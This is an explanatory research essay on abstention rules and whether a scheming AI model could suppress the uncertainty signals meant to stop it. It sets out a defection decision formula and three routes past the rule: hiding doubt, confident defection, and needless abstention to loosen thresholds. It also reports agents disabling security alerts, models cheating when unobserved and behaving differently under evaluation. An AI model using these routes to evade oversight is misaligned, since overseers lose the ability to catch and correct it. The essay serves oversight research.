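# Strategic Non-Abstention: Can a Deceptive AI Model Suppress the Uncertainty Signals Meant to Stop It?

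## What does an abstention rule assume about the model it governs?

Selective prediction is the area of machine learning that studies systems that can decline to answer. For example, a classifier of medical scans may label the easy ones and pass the rest to a radiologist, and a language model may reply "I don't know" to some questions. AI safety researchers have adapted this idea into the abstention rule, which stops an AI system from acting, or passes the decision to a human, when an uncertainty score crosses a threshold. When the system asks a trusted human to decide instead of acting, the request is called a query. Some safety proposals rely heavily on such rules so that the system acts on inputs where it is reliable and a person handles the others.

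The rule can fail simply because the uncertainty score predicts error poorly. It could also fail because the model has some influence over the score and something to gain from keeping it low. Strategic non-abstention occurs when the system acts where the rule should have stopped it, because the model has kept the score low or chosen an input where the score is low.

### When to answer and when to stop

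In the notation of *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a selective predictor consists of a function f that produces answers and a function g that decides for each input x whether to release the answer or abstain. Coverage is the fraction of inputs the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, which for right-or-wrong questions is the error rate. In practice, g usually compares an uncertainty score s(x) with a threshold τ and releases the answer if s(x) ≤ τ. The uncertainty source is whatever produces s(x).

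In 1970, Chow worked out where the abstention threshold should sit, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the modern statement of the rule. The rule assigns a loss ε to abstaining and compares it with the expected loss of the best available answer to each input. The model should answer if the expected loss is below ε and abstain if it is above; if the two are equal, it can do either. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which an abstention has a loss of 0.2 and an error has a loss of 1. A yes-or-no classifier should then answer only if one of the labels has a probability above 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

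Suppose a system faces 100 questions under those penalties. It has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 55% chance on the other 40. If it answers everything, the expected number of errors is 21 (3 from the easy group and 18 from the hard one). Under Chow's rule it answers the 60 and skips the 40, because answering a hard question carries an expected loss of 0.45, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. Coverage falls to 60%, the expected error rate among the answers falls from 21% to 5%, and the total expected loss falls from 21 to 11.

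Real models show the same trade-off, but less steeply. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested the language model Qwen-7B on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, and used a likelihood score to select which answers to release. The error rate was 37.5% when 80% of the answers were released, and still 25.7% when only half were.

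Chow's version requires a numerical penalty for abstaining, which designers often don't know. They can instead fix a tolerable error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that all of these lead to the same kind of rule, and that the score only needs to rank inputs by how likely the model is to get them wrong. Designers can correct for a score that is uniformly too high by moving the threshold, but this doesn't help if the score ranks a high-risk input among the safe ones.

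### Ignorance, chance and calibration

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use two examples to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, such as whether a coin will land heads or tails. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more knowledge would remove, such as whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds on both questions, but a dictionary would settle only the second. The difference hardly matters if a system has to answer regardless, but it matters a good deal if the system may decline, because handing over to a better-informed human helps with the Swahili word and not with the coin.

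Whether uncertainty counts as chance (aleatoric) or ignorance (epistemic) depends on what information is available. As *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, anyone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict how it lands better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. A single model also has trouble telling the two apart. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard decomposition, which averages the predictions of all the models that the training data leave plausible. The total uncertainty of that average equals the models' average individual uncertainty (the aleatoric part) plus a term for how much they disagree (the epistemic part). A deployed language model is only one model, so the disagreement term is zero and the formula counts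 ignorance as chance. This is one reason to consult several models.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence turn out to be true. A forecaster who gives the same probability every day, equal to the long-run average, is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which days to worry about. Calibration at each step also doesn't guarantee calibration over a whole task, because it doesn't determine whether errors at different steps tend to occur together. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent (a model that acts in a series of steps) that has two steps to complete. Each succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is calibrated at both. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of overall success. But the real chance is 50% if both steps need the same coin toss to land heads, and zero if the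 first needs heads and the second needs tails.

### Inputs that training did not reach

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the system met in training or testing. Sometimes the difference is obvious. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that learned from weather reports with temperatures around 10°C and then receives reports from hotter countries, where temperatures are around 20°C. The difference is harder to spot in their other example, where a model learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, training cannot distinguish a model that predicts whether the code works from one that predicts what the engineer would say about it. The two give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and such code need not look unusual.

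The same ambiguity underlies the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a model to report what it knows about things its overseers cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that holds a diamond, with cameras watching it and an AI system running the defences. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose footage looks good to people. Some of those plans keep the diamond safe, but others swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras and produce footage that looks just as good. Since the system predicted that footage correctly, it must in some sense have represented the tampering. A natural approach is therefore to train an extra output, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can grade the reporter only on cases simple enough for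 them to follow. One possible reporter translates what the system has worked out about the vault, while another predicts what a human viewer would conclude from the footage. If the graders make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers on every graded case and get the same training loss. But when a theft is clever enough to fool people, the second reporter still answers that the diamond is safe.

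Friedl and colleagues state this as a theorem. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other inputs, and the training method doesn't favor any one of the models that perform equally well in training. Then the method may produce a model that imitates the evaluator rather than an honest model. The theorem shows that an honest model isn't guaranteed, but honest models could still be the usual outcome.

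A worst-case guarantee requires acceptable behaviour on every input, including rare ones that nobody tested. Training cannot provide this because it constrains behaviour only on inputs like those the model has seen. With an abstention rule, designers need only good behaviour on familiar inputs, which training can plausibly provide, and a signal that detects unfamiliar inputs so that the system stops on them.

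The substitute is only partial, even if the signal works. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes responding to a flagged betrayal by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input. This response falls short if the shutdown would itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can supply the right answer for that input.

An uncertainty signal that works on one dataset often fails on another, even without deception. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to decide which of the model Qwen3-14B's answers to release. Their scoring rule is Chow's in another form. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15, a mistake scores −0.85 and an abstention scores 0, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 85%. They trained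 and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. There, compared with a filter built on the model's own calibrated confidence, it raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions, the unchanged selector still beat the confidence filter but scored worse than a system that always abstains. Both datasets consist of factual questions in English, so this shift is small compared with what a deployed system might meet.

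### Scheming and defection

A scheming, or deceptively aligned, model behaves well during training or while watched so that it can pursue a different goal later. A defection is an action that serves that goal against the wishes of the model's overseers. The Alignment Research Center gives the deliberately silly example of a video predictor whose real goal is to maximize paperclip production. It predicts accurately in training because it concludes that it must do so to survive. Once deployed, it makes false predictions when they would help a robot rebellion that leads to more paperclips.

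Definitions of scheming differ in how much they require. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counts any covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the developers or deployers, including sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. *SchemeArena* (2026) is stricter and requires deliberate concealment and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) splits the general claim into parts that can be doubted separately: that a model has goals that diverge from ours, that it tends to pursue them by itself, and that it knows of the divergence and hides it. Strategic non-abstention also requires that the model can affect the score, or at least tell which inputs will get a low one.

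*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several documented cases of models deceiving people for a purpose. In one, GPT-4 falsely claimed a vision impairment to get help with a CAPTCHA. In another, a model traded on inside information and then covered it up. Neither case depended on an uncertainty score, so they are evidence that models can deceive people, but they leave open whether a model can suppress the uncertainty signals meant to stop it.

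### Errors that nobody chooses

The abstention rule assumes that the score may be very noisy, but that nothing chooses its errors for its own gain. In the set-up that Franc and colleagues use, inputs and correct answers come from a fixed random process, and the designer picks both the classifier and the abstention function to minimise one expected loss. The designer is the only party with an objective.

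If a model's errors fall without regard to the stakes, its average error rate is informative about risk. Suppose a calibrated system takes 10,000 actions at 99% confidence, so that about 100 go wrong, and an error would be disastrous on ten of the 10,000. The expected number of disasters is then 0.1. But a model that chooses where its errors fall could place ten of its 100 errors on those ten actions without changing its calibration.

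This would be hard to detect from outside. Shi and colleagues distinguish false confidence that arises as a side effect of training from confidence that a model feigns to advance an objective, and they stress that the two can produce the same output. Telling them apart requires evidence that the model has an objective, that it represents the deception as serving that objective, and that it chose the output for that reason. Better calibration would not solve a further problem, which is that the overseers don't know whether the model is about to defect, even though the model itself may have no doubt.

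### Where the score could come from

Lin and colleagues sort the uncertainty signals for a single answer by the access they need. Some use only what the model writes, and others use its token probabilities, its internal states or an ensemble. Against a scheming model, it is more useful to sort uncertainty sources by how much the governed model influences each. The table below does this, roughly from most influence to least. A detector the model cannot influence can still be bad at recognising unfamiliar inputs, and a model may never have learned to exploit the influence it has.

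| Uncertainty source | What produces the score | What the governed model influences |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own report | The model states how confident it is | The whole score, since the model writes it |
| A probe | A small classifier trained to read a property, such as doubt or dishonesty, from the model's internal activations | The activations, though not the classifier that reads them |
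| Mechanistic anomaly detection | A test that flags a familiar kind of output when it arises for reasons that did not operate on trusted data | Its own computation, both on the trusted data and on the new input |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences among the predictions of several models on the same input | Its own prediction, and the others' only if the models coordinate |
| An input-only detector | A separate system that judges how unfamiliar an input is, without using the model's outputs or internals | Not the score, but possibly the choice of input on which to defect |
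| A predictor with no stake | A separate model trained so that it gains nothing from whether the system acts or abstains | Nothing directly; the open question is whether the predictor has acquired a stake of its own |

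## Why would a deceptive model fail to abstain exactly where defection pays?

On most inputs, a scheming model has no reason to tamper with its uncertainty score. It gains nothing by defecting when asked to summarise a report or fix a spreadsheet, so it can answer well, report its doubts honestly and build up a good record. It has an incentive to keep the score low only on the few inputs where defecting would advance its own goal.

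### When defection beats waiting

Suppose a scheming model meets such an input. Let q be the chance that the abstention rule stops it, G the gain from a defection that goes through, and L the loss if the rule stops it and the overseers examine what it was trying to do (they might retrain it, for example). Let W be the value of waiting, which is what the model expects to get by behaving well now and keeping later opportunities open. A model that maximises its expected gain defects when

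(1 − q)G − qL > W,

or equivalently when q is below (G − W)/(G + L).

Take G = 100, L = 50 and W = 20. The cut-off is then 80/150, or about 0.53. If the rule has a 60% chance of stopping the defection, defecting is worth 40 − 30 = 10, which is less than 20, so the model waits. If the chance falls to 40%, defecting is worth 60 − 20 = 40, so the model defects. The model's goal, abilities and stakes are the same in both cases. Only q differs, and the model could change q if it could influence the uncertainty score.

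If overseers block the action but never investigate it, the model loses little by trying, so L is close to zero and the cut-off rises to 0.8. If the model would lose 400 instead of 50 from an investigation, the cut-off falls to 0.16. A rule therefore deters much more when someone investigates each stop.

The value of waiting is harder to estimate. In *New report*, a summary of his study *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) doubts that it is always high. Training might keep changing the model's goals even if it behaves well, and the goals that survive might not gain enough power later to make playing along worthwhile. With W at zero, the model in the example would defect at up to a 67% chance of being stopped, and overseers would catch many such attempts. With W at 70, it would defect only if that chance were below 20%. Patient models are therefore harder for an abstention rule to catch, because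 they defect only when the rule is unlikely to be triggered.

The model must also allow for the chance that the opportunity is a staged test. Suppose overseers always catch a defection in a test, and the rule stops 10% of real ones. If the model thinks there is a 50% chance of a test, its overall q is 0.55 and it waits. If it puts the chance at 20%, q is 0.28 and it defects. The decision depends on the model's own estimate of q, so a model that underestimates q will defect too early. The model doesn't have to work through the formula, since training could produce habits that roughly follow it.

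### Three routes past the rule

A deceptive model can hide real doubt. For example, an agent that handles a company's payments might see an opportunity to divert money for its own purposes, but think there is only a 60% chance that the bank will accept the transfer. Reporting 60% would trigger the abstention rule, so the agent reports 95%. In the taxonomy of Shi and colleagues, a model can do this by feigning confidence, by not mentioning its doubt, or by fitting its stated confidence to what the listener expects. Existing tests cover these methods unevenly. All 50 deception benchmarks they surveyed test for fabricated statements, but only nine test for omissions, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

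The agent may also have no doubt to hide. If it is sure the bank will accept the transfer, it can honestly report 99% confidence that the payment will go through. Better calibration wouldn't lower this number, because the number is right. In Alignment Research Center's example of a deceptive video predictor, the predictor's answers on the training data vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In a defection, the answers vary with what the strategy requires. A model can be certain about both the world and its strategy, in which case there is no doubt for an uncertainty score to detect.

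The last route is to abstain needlessly on other inputs so that the overseers relax the threshold. Suppose people have time to review 5% of a system's cases, and an honest model would send them 5%. If the model also sends another 5% it could easily have handled, the overseers have to let half of the flagged cases through to stay within their limit. If the designers had fixed coverage in advance, the threshold would adjust automatically. The looser threshold then lowers q on every input, including a later one where defection pays. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) gives a similar invented example, in which a model hides its abilities to seem harmless and begins to pursue its real objectives as its designers become less vigilant.

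Needless abstention leaves far more evidence than the other two routes. The model has to abstain many times, mostly on inputs that people can check, and it is visibly inconsistent if it declines questions in deployment that it answers easily elsewhere. Overseers can look for this inconsistency before they move the threshold. A single confident defection leaves no comparable record in the scores.

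### Doubt about the answer and doubt about approval

The payment agent's honest 99% is the probability that the transfer will go through. The probability that the overseers would approve of the transfer if they understood it is perhaps 0.01. Only this second probability gives the agent a reason to stop, so a score based on the first lets it act. The second probability has to be defined by what the overseers would approve if they understood the action, because approval alone can be won by deception. In the vault example of Christiano and colleagues, people who saw only the footage would happily approve a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake.

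The distinction also matters for systems that aren't deceptive. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. An agent can be quite sure how to switch off an alert and still have good reason to doubt that the user wants it off.

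Designers also need a score that distinguishes approval from objection. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is highest when a probability is 50% and falls towards zero as it nears 0% or 100%. A model that is 99% sure its overseers would object therefore gets the same low entropy as one that is 99% sure they would agree. The rule should instead stop the system unless the probability of approval is high, so that it stops a model that is either unsure or sure of an objection.

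Asking about approval doesn't prevent a defection if the model reports its own score. But to pass, the payment agent now has to lie by claiming that the overseers would approve when it expects them to object, and a lie detector could detect that.

### Why average tests miss twenty inputs in a million

Suppose a system handles a million inputs and defection pays on 20 of them. A standard way to measure calibration is to average the gap between stated confidence and actual success over all inputs. Even if the model reports 100% confidence on all 20 and is wrong every time, the average moves by at most 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002. If a system is right 95% of the time, its accuracy measured on a million inputs varies by about 0.0002 through chance alone, ten times as much. If the model defects confidently and the test checks only whether its predictions came true, the 20 defections might not add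 any error.

Random audits do better, but not well enough. An audit of 10,000 inputs covers 1% of the million, so each of the 20 defections has a 99% chance of escaping it. The chance that all 20 escape is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so the audit has about an 18% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance would require auditing about 139,000 inputs. These figures assume that auditors recognise every defection they examine. If they recognise only half, the 18% falls to about 10%.

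The chance falls in the same way if the model recognises half of the audits and behaves well during them. Whether it can recognise an audit depends on how the audit works. A model might notice that a staged scenario is artificial, but it can't tell which of its real actions someone will later draw at random from the logs. Auditing real logs therefore avoids this problem, although it finds a defection only after the damage is done. Overseers can also concentrate on the inputs with the highest stakes. If all 20 defections fall among the 10,000 most consequential inputs, auditing those 10,000 covers them all. However, it is hard to know in advance which inputs the model would find worth defecting on.

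### Does the goal come from the model or the prompt?

For strategic non-abstention, a model needs a lasting goal, the ability to recognise an opportunity to defect, some knowledge of the rule, and some influence on the score. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Models will pursue a long-term goal covertly if researchers give them one. *SchemeArena* stress-tested five agents, varying factors such as goals, hints and oversight separately. Some scheming occurred even with every factor switched off, but adding a long-term goal pushed all five agents to high rates. Light hints were enough to bring Qwen models close to the maximum, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed ones. Because the experimenters supplied the goal, the result is better evidence of what models do with such a goal than of whether training produces one.

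*Lessons from a Chimp* takes the objection further, arguing that scheming studies usually lack a theory of how a model weighs conflicting goals. Without one, when a prompt contains two such goals and the model follows one of them, researchers can't tell whether it is scheming or just following instructions. The paper also criticises many of the scenarios as elaborate fictions that seem designed to bring out unethical behaviour.

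### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, is the best-measured of the preconditions. It matters because a model that mistakes tests for real opportunities to defect will get caught.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families. If the ratings for both kinds of transcript followed bell curves of equal width, a model at 0.89 would still misclassify about one transcript in five. That error rate is high for a model that must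 never get caught, but a scheming model only needs to find a few inputs that it can classify confidently.

The benchmark measures what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or whether it changes what they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of this awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) therefore suggests treating evaluation awareness as several partly related phenomena rather than one property.

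Silence is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most safety evaluations as in deployment. This is a good sign that the evaluations were realistic, but the report warns that it doesn't show Beam was unaware of being tested.

The effect on behaviour varies a great deal:

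- The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* covers an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which special training cut covert actions from around 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests, since the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced scheming.
- In an experiment that peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, calls very tentative, a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark cut the rate of cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line moved its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.
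- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern. They compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar real cases, and all six did worse in the test.

The gap in Hsu and Arnesen's study ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. The models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they saw the warning as something to ignore. The test and real cases matched only approximately.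 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

A model can also change its behaviour under testing without having a hidden goal. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when the prompt mentioned an alignment test. For nine of them, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. Responding to such a cue is much simpler than planning around a rule.

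Developers' own measurements suggest that evaluation awareness is rising. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an analysis of the internals of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. The analysis linked a representation of being tested to a substantive choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic said little about whether those choices became better or worse. The finding still matters for abstention because a model that behaves differently in audits could make an abstention rule look more reliable than it is.

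### Knowledge of the rule and influence on the score

To exploit a rule, a model needs some idea of what will trigger it, as well as the ability to recognise a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. In o3, this reasoning increased during capabilities training, before any safety training. A model can therefore start thinking about oversight without developers teaching it to.

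The same study found no sign that this reasoning came with bad intentions. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* quotes the researchers as saying that the model never took on a misaligned persona and that it very rarely cheated successfully on its training tasks. They consider metagaming generally useful and harmless in itself, but also a prerequisite for getting around monitoring. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that models often guess wrong about what overseers measure, and a model that misunderstands the rule could easily trigger it by accident.

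How much a model can influence its uncertainty score depends on where the score comes from, but there is some evidence that models are getting better at evading one kind of monitor. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, reports that in some tests it evades monitors of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Those monitors look for misbehaviour rather than uncertainty, so the finding applies only loosely to an abstention rule.

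### Are current models consistent enough?

The sceptical case is that current models have some of these abilities but don't combine them to pursue a stable goal. Under a demanding standard that Apollo Research set in 2023, a model whose deception disappears when someone changes the system prompt to ask for honesty has behaved deceptively but is not deceptively aligned. Apollo also noted that current models tend to have inconsistent preferences that depend heavily on context.

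Later results fit this description. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy, as Fadelli describes in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring their answers. The gap averaged 49.5 percentage points for a DeepSeek model and 5.1 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة*. But about a quarter of the variation came from the pairing of model and value, so a model could be steady on one value but not on another. The wording of the rules and the order of the options also affected some of the gaps. If a model consistently pursued one hidden goal, these details should matter much less.

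*SchemeArena* found another inconsistency in agents under pressure, which often reasoned about scheming but then didn't scheme. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study looked worse in tests than in real use, which is the opposite of what would help a scheming model.

How reassuring this is depends on the route. Needless abstention requires the most consistency, because the model gives up answers now for a looser threshold later, often in separate conversations that share no memory. The model would have to arrive at the same plan in each conversation, and if several models check one another, they would also have to defect at the same time. A confident defection could happen within one long task, so the goal would have to last only that long, and it could come from the prompt, as in *SchemeArena*. The model would have no uncertainty to hide, so an abstention rule based on its confidence in the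 answer would let it act even if it never tried to influence the score.

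## Can the model's own confidence report be trusted when it decides whether the model acts?

The simplest uncertainty signal is the model's own report of its confidence. The model fully controls this score, so it needs an incentive to report it truthfully. Statisticians have a standard method for giving forecasters this incentive, but it assumes that the forecaster doesn't care what anyone does with the forecast.

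### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule rewards or penalises a forecaster according to what she predicted and what then happened. The rule is proper if she can never expect a better score than the one she gets by reporting her real belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score, a common strictly proper rule, charges the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose a model believes that an action will succeed with probability p and reports r. Its expected penalty is

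p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's report affects only the first term, which is zero if r = p and positive otherwise. At p = 0.3, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21. A dishonest report of 0.8 adds 0.5² = 0.25, which brings the expected penalty to 0.46.

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows how to build a proper scoring rule from any decision problem. The decision maker acts as if the forecast were true, and the forecaster is penalized by whatever the decision maker loses. With the earlier penalties of 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, the system should act only when confidence is above 80%. If a model believes 0.3 but reports 0.9, the system acts, and the expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.7. If the model bears that loss too, it has no reason to exaggerate. A scheming model doesn't inherently share the overseers' losses,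 so the scoring rule has to impose them.

### When crossing the threshold is worth something

Now suppose the abstention rule lets the model act whenever its report reaches a threshold t, and acting is worth B to the model, measured in the same units as the penalty. If p is already above t, the model can act without lying. If p is below t, the cheapest lie that works is to report exactly t, which costs (t − p)² more than the truth. The model therefore misreports whenever

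B > (t − p)².

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.8, the penalty for lying is 0.25, so the model lies if it gains 0.3 from acting but not if it gains 0.2. The penalty is smallest when p is just below the threshold. If the gain from acting, B, is 0.1, the model misreports at any p between about 0.48 and 0.8.

Overseers can multiply the penalty by a factor k, so that the penalty for the lie becomes k(t − p)². With B still at 0.1, the model lies only when its belief is between 0.7 and 0.8 if k is 10, and between 0.79 and 0.8 if k is 1,000. No multiplier eliminates every lie, but the remaining ones do little harm in ordinary work, because an action with a 79% chance of success is almost as safe as one with an 80% chance.

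Overseers who know B can make the right decisions even when many of the reports are false. Suppose they want the system to act only when the true chance is at least 80%, and B/k is 0.01. They can set the threshold at 0.9, because a model that believes the chance is at least 80% will accept the penalty for any exaggeration needed to reach 0.9, and a model that believes it is lower won't.

None of this works well if B is unknown and varies enormously between inputs. For a scheming model, B might be near zero on a million routine inputs and 100 on twenty others. Deterring a lie worth 100 at p = 0.3 takes a factor above 400, and a confidence score weighted that heavily in training would outweigh the reward for doing the task. For any factor k, even a model that is sure of failure loses only 0.64k by reporting 0.8, so if B is larger, the model lies whatever it believes.

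The penalty also has to matter to the model. Instead of losing money, as a human forecaster would, a model gets a lower reward in training or runs a higher risk of retraining. If the model's goal has nothing to do with reward, either penalty matters only because it affects what the model can do later. If a defection puts the model beyond its overseers' control, they may never be able to impose the penalty.

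### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analysed this problem for human experts. In his example, a mayor has to hold a ceremony either in the park or in a banquet hall, and she will book the hall if the forecast chance of rain is high enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it. Under an ordinary scoring rule, he exaggerates the chance of rain whenever his real forecast is slightly below her threshold.

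Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the forecaster's private gain from his pay. If the kickback is worth 0.1, the mayor pays the usual score minus 0.1 when she books the hall, so only accuracy affects the forecaster's total. Boutilier proves that every proper payment rule has to include this deduction. The mayor needn't reveal her threshold in advance, because she can make the deduction after she decides. Hiding the threshold without making the deduction weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, since the forecaster can still guess the threshold.

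The mayor can deduct the right amount only if she knows the size of the kickback. If she knows each of the forecaster's possible gains only to within a range δ, he can gain at most 2δ by lying. A steeper penalty also limits how far his report strays from his belief, but it has to be four times as steep to halve Boutilier's bound on the misreport. She needs the steep penalty only near her threshold, because a lie elsewhere doesn't change her decision. Overseers who don't know whether a model has a hidden goal can't say what an action is worth to it, so for a scheming model δ is as large as the largest gain they can't rule out.

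Boutilier also suggests randomising the decision, so that a small change in the forecast only slightly changes the chance of each venue. He expects this could restore truthful forecasts if the penalty is steep enough, though the mayor would sometimes have to choose the worse venue. With a Brier penalty and no deduction, randomising doesn't fully restore truthfulness. A very small exaggeration barely raises the penalty, which grows with the square of the exaggeration, but it still raises the chance of the preferred decision. The forecaster would therefore exaggerate slightly in every forecast instead of substantially in those near the threshold.

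In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), Lovén and Tarkoma model AI oversight similarly. An approval rule turns the agent's reported chance of success into a decision, and an accuracy weight sets the penalty for each unit of miscalibration. This weight corresponds to k in the calculation above, so the same difficulty arises when the agent's stake is unknown.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

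Scoring can reward a false report even if the forecaster has no stake in the decision. Suppose a director asks a forecaster about two plans, intends to try whichever has the better forecast, and can score only the forecast for the plan she tries. The forecaster believes that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B a 10% chance. If he reports this honestly, the director tries A, and his expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If he reports 5% for A and 10% for B, she tries B, and his expected penalty is 0.09. He does better by steering her towards the worse plan, because its failure is easier to predict.

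Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, prove that no symmetric scoring rule gives good incentives when the decision maker always picks the action with the highest forecast. They construct an asymmetric rule that works better for a single expert. They also show that when several agents trade in a market that guides the decision, an agent can always benefit from exaggerating. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that the problem arises because the decision maker takes only one action, so she can check only the forecast for that action. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that deterministic decision rules such as "pick the highest" don't always reward truthful forecasts, whichever scoring rule is used.

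The usual remedy is to give every action some chance of being tried, including those with bad forecasts. If the director tries a plan only 1% of the time, forecasters' payments must be multiplied by about 100 when she does try it, so they vary widely. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that this exposes the decision maker to large worst-case losses. The equivalent in an abstention rule would be to let the system act occasionally even when its reported confidence is too low. That may be acceptable for trivia questions, but it is hard to justify if a single error could be disastrous.

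A confidence report is sometimes easier to check when the model is answering a question than when it is taking an action, because nobody finds out what a blocked action, such as a payment, would have done. If the system passes a question to a human who then finds the right answer, the overseers can compare it with the answer the model would have given and score the confidence report without releasing the model's answer. *Proxy Forecasting* similarly proposes asking for forecasts of related quantities that the decision maker can observe whatever she decides. Neither method removes the model's own stake in acting.

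### A game of confidence and reputation

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that has a stake in the decision and whose failures are revealed only if it acts. The agent gets no reward for accuracy, so only its reputation restrains it.

The game has two players, a user and an AI agent, and two rounds. In each round the user has a task worth 1. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.50 in effort, or pay the agent 0.10 to attempt it. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It then reports one of those two numbers. Delegating an easy task is worth 0.75 to the user on average and delegating a hard one only 0.05, compared with 0.50 for doing it herself. She therefore wants to delegate only if the chance of success is above 60%. The agent collects its fee whether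 it succeeds or fails.

The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or strategic, or whether its ability is high or low. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees. If the agent has high ability, 80% of its tasks are easy, compared with 20% if it has low ability. The user starts with a probability for each trait and updates both on the evidence. She sees whether the agent succeeds only on tasks she delegates.

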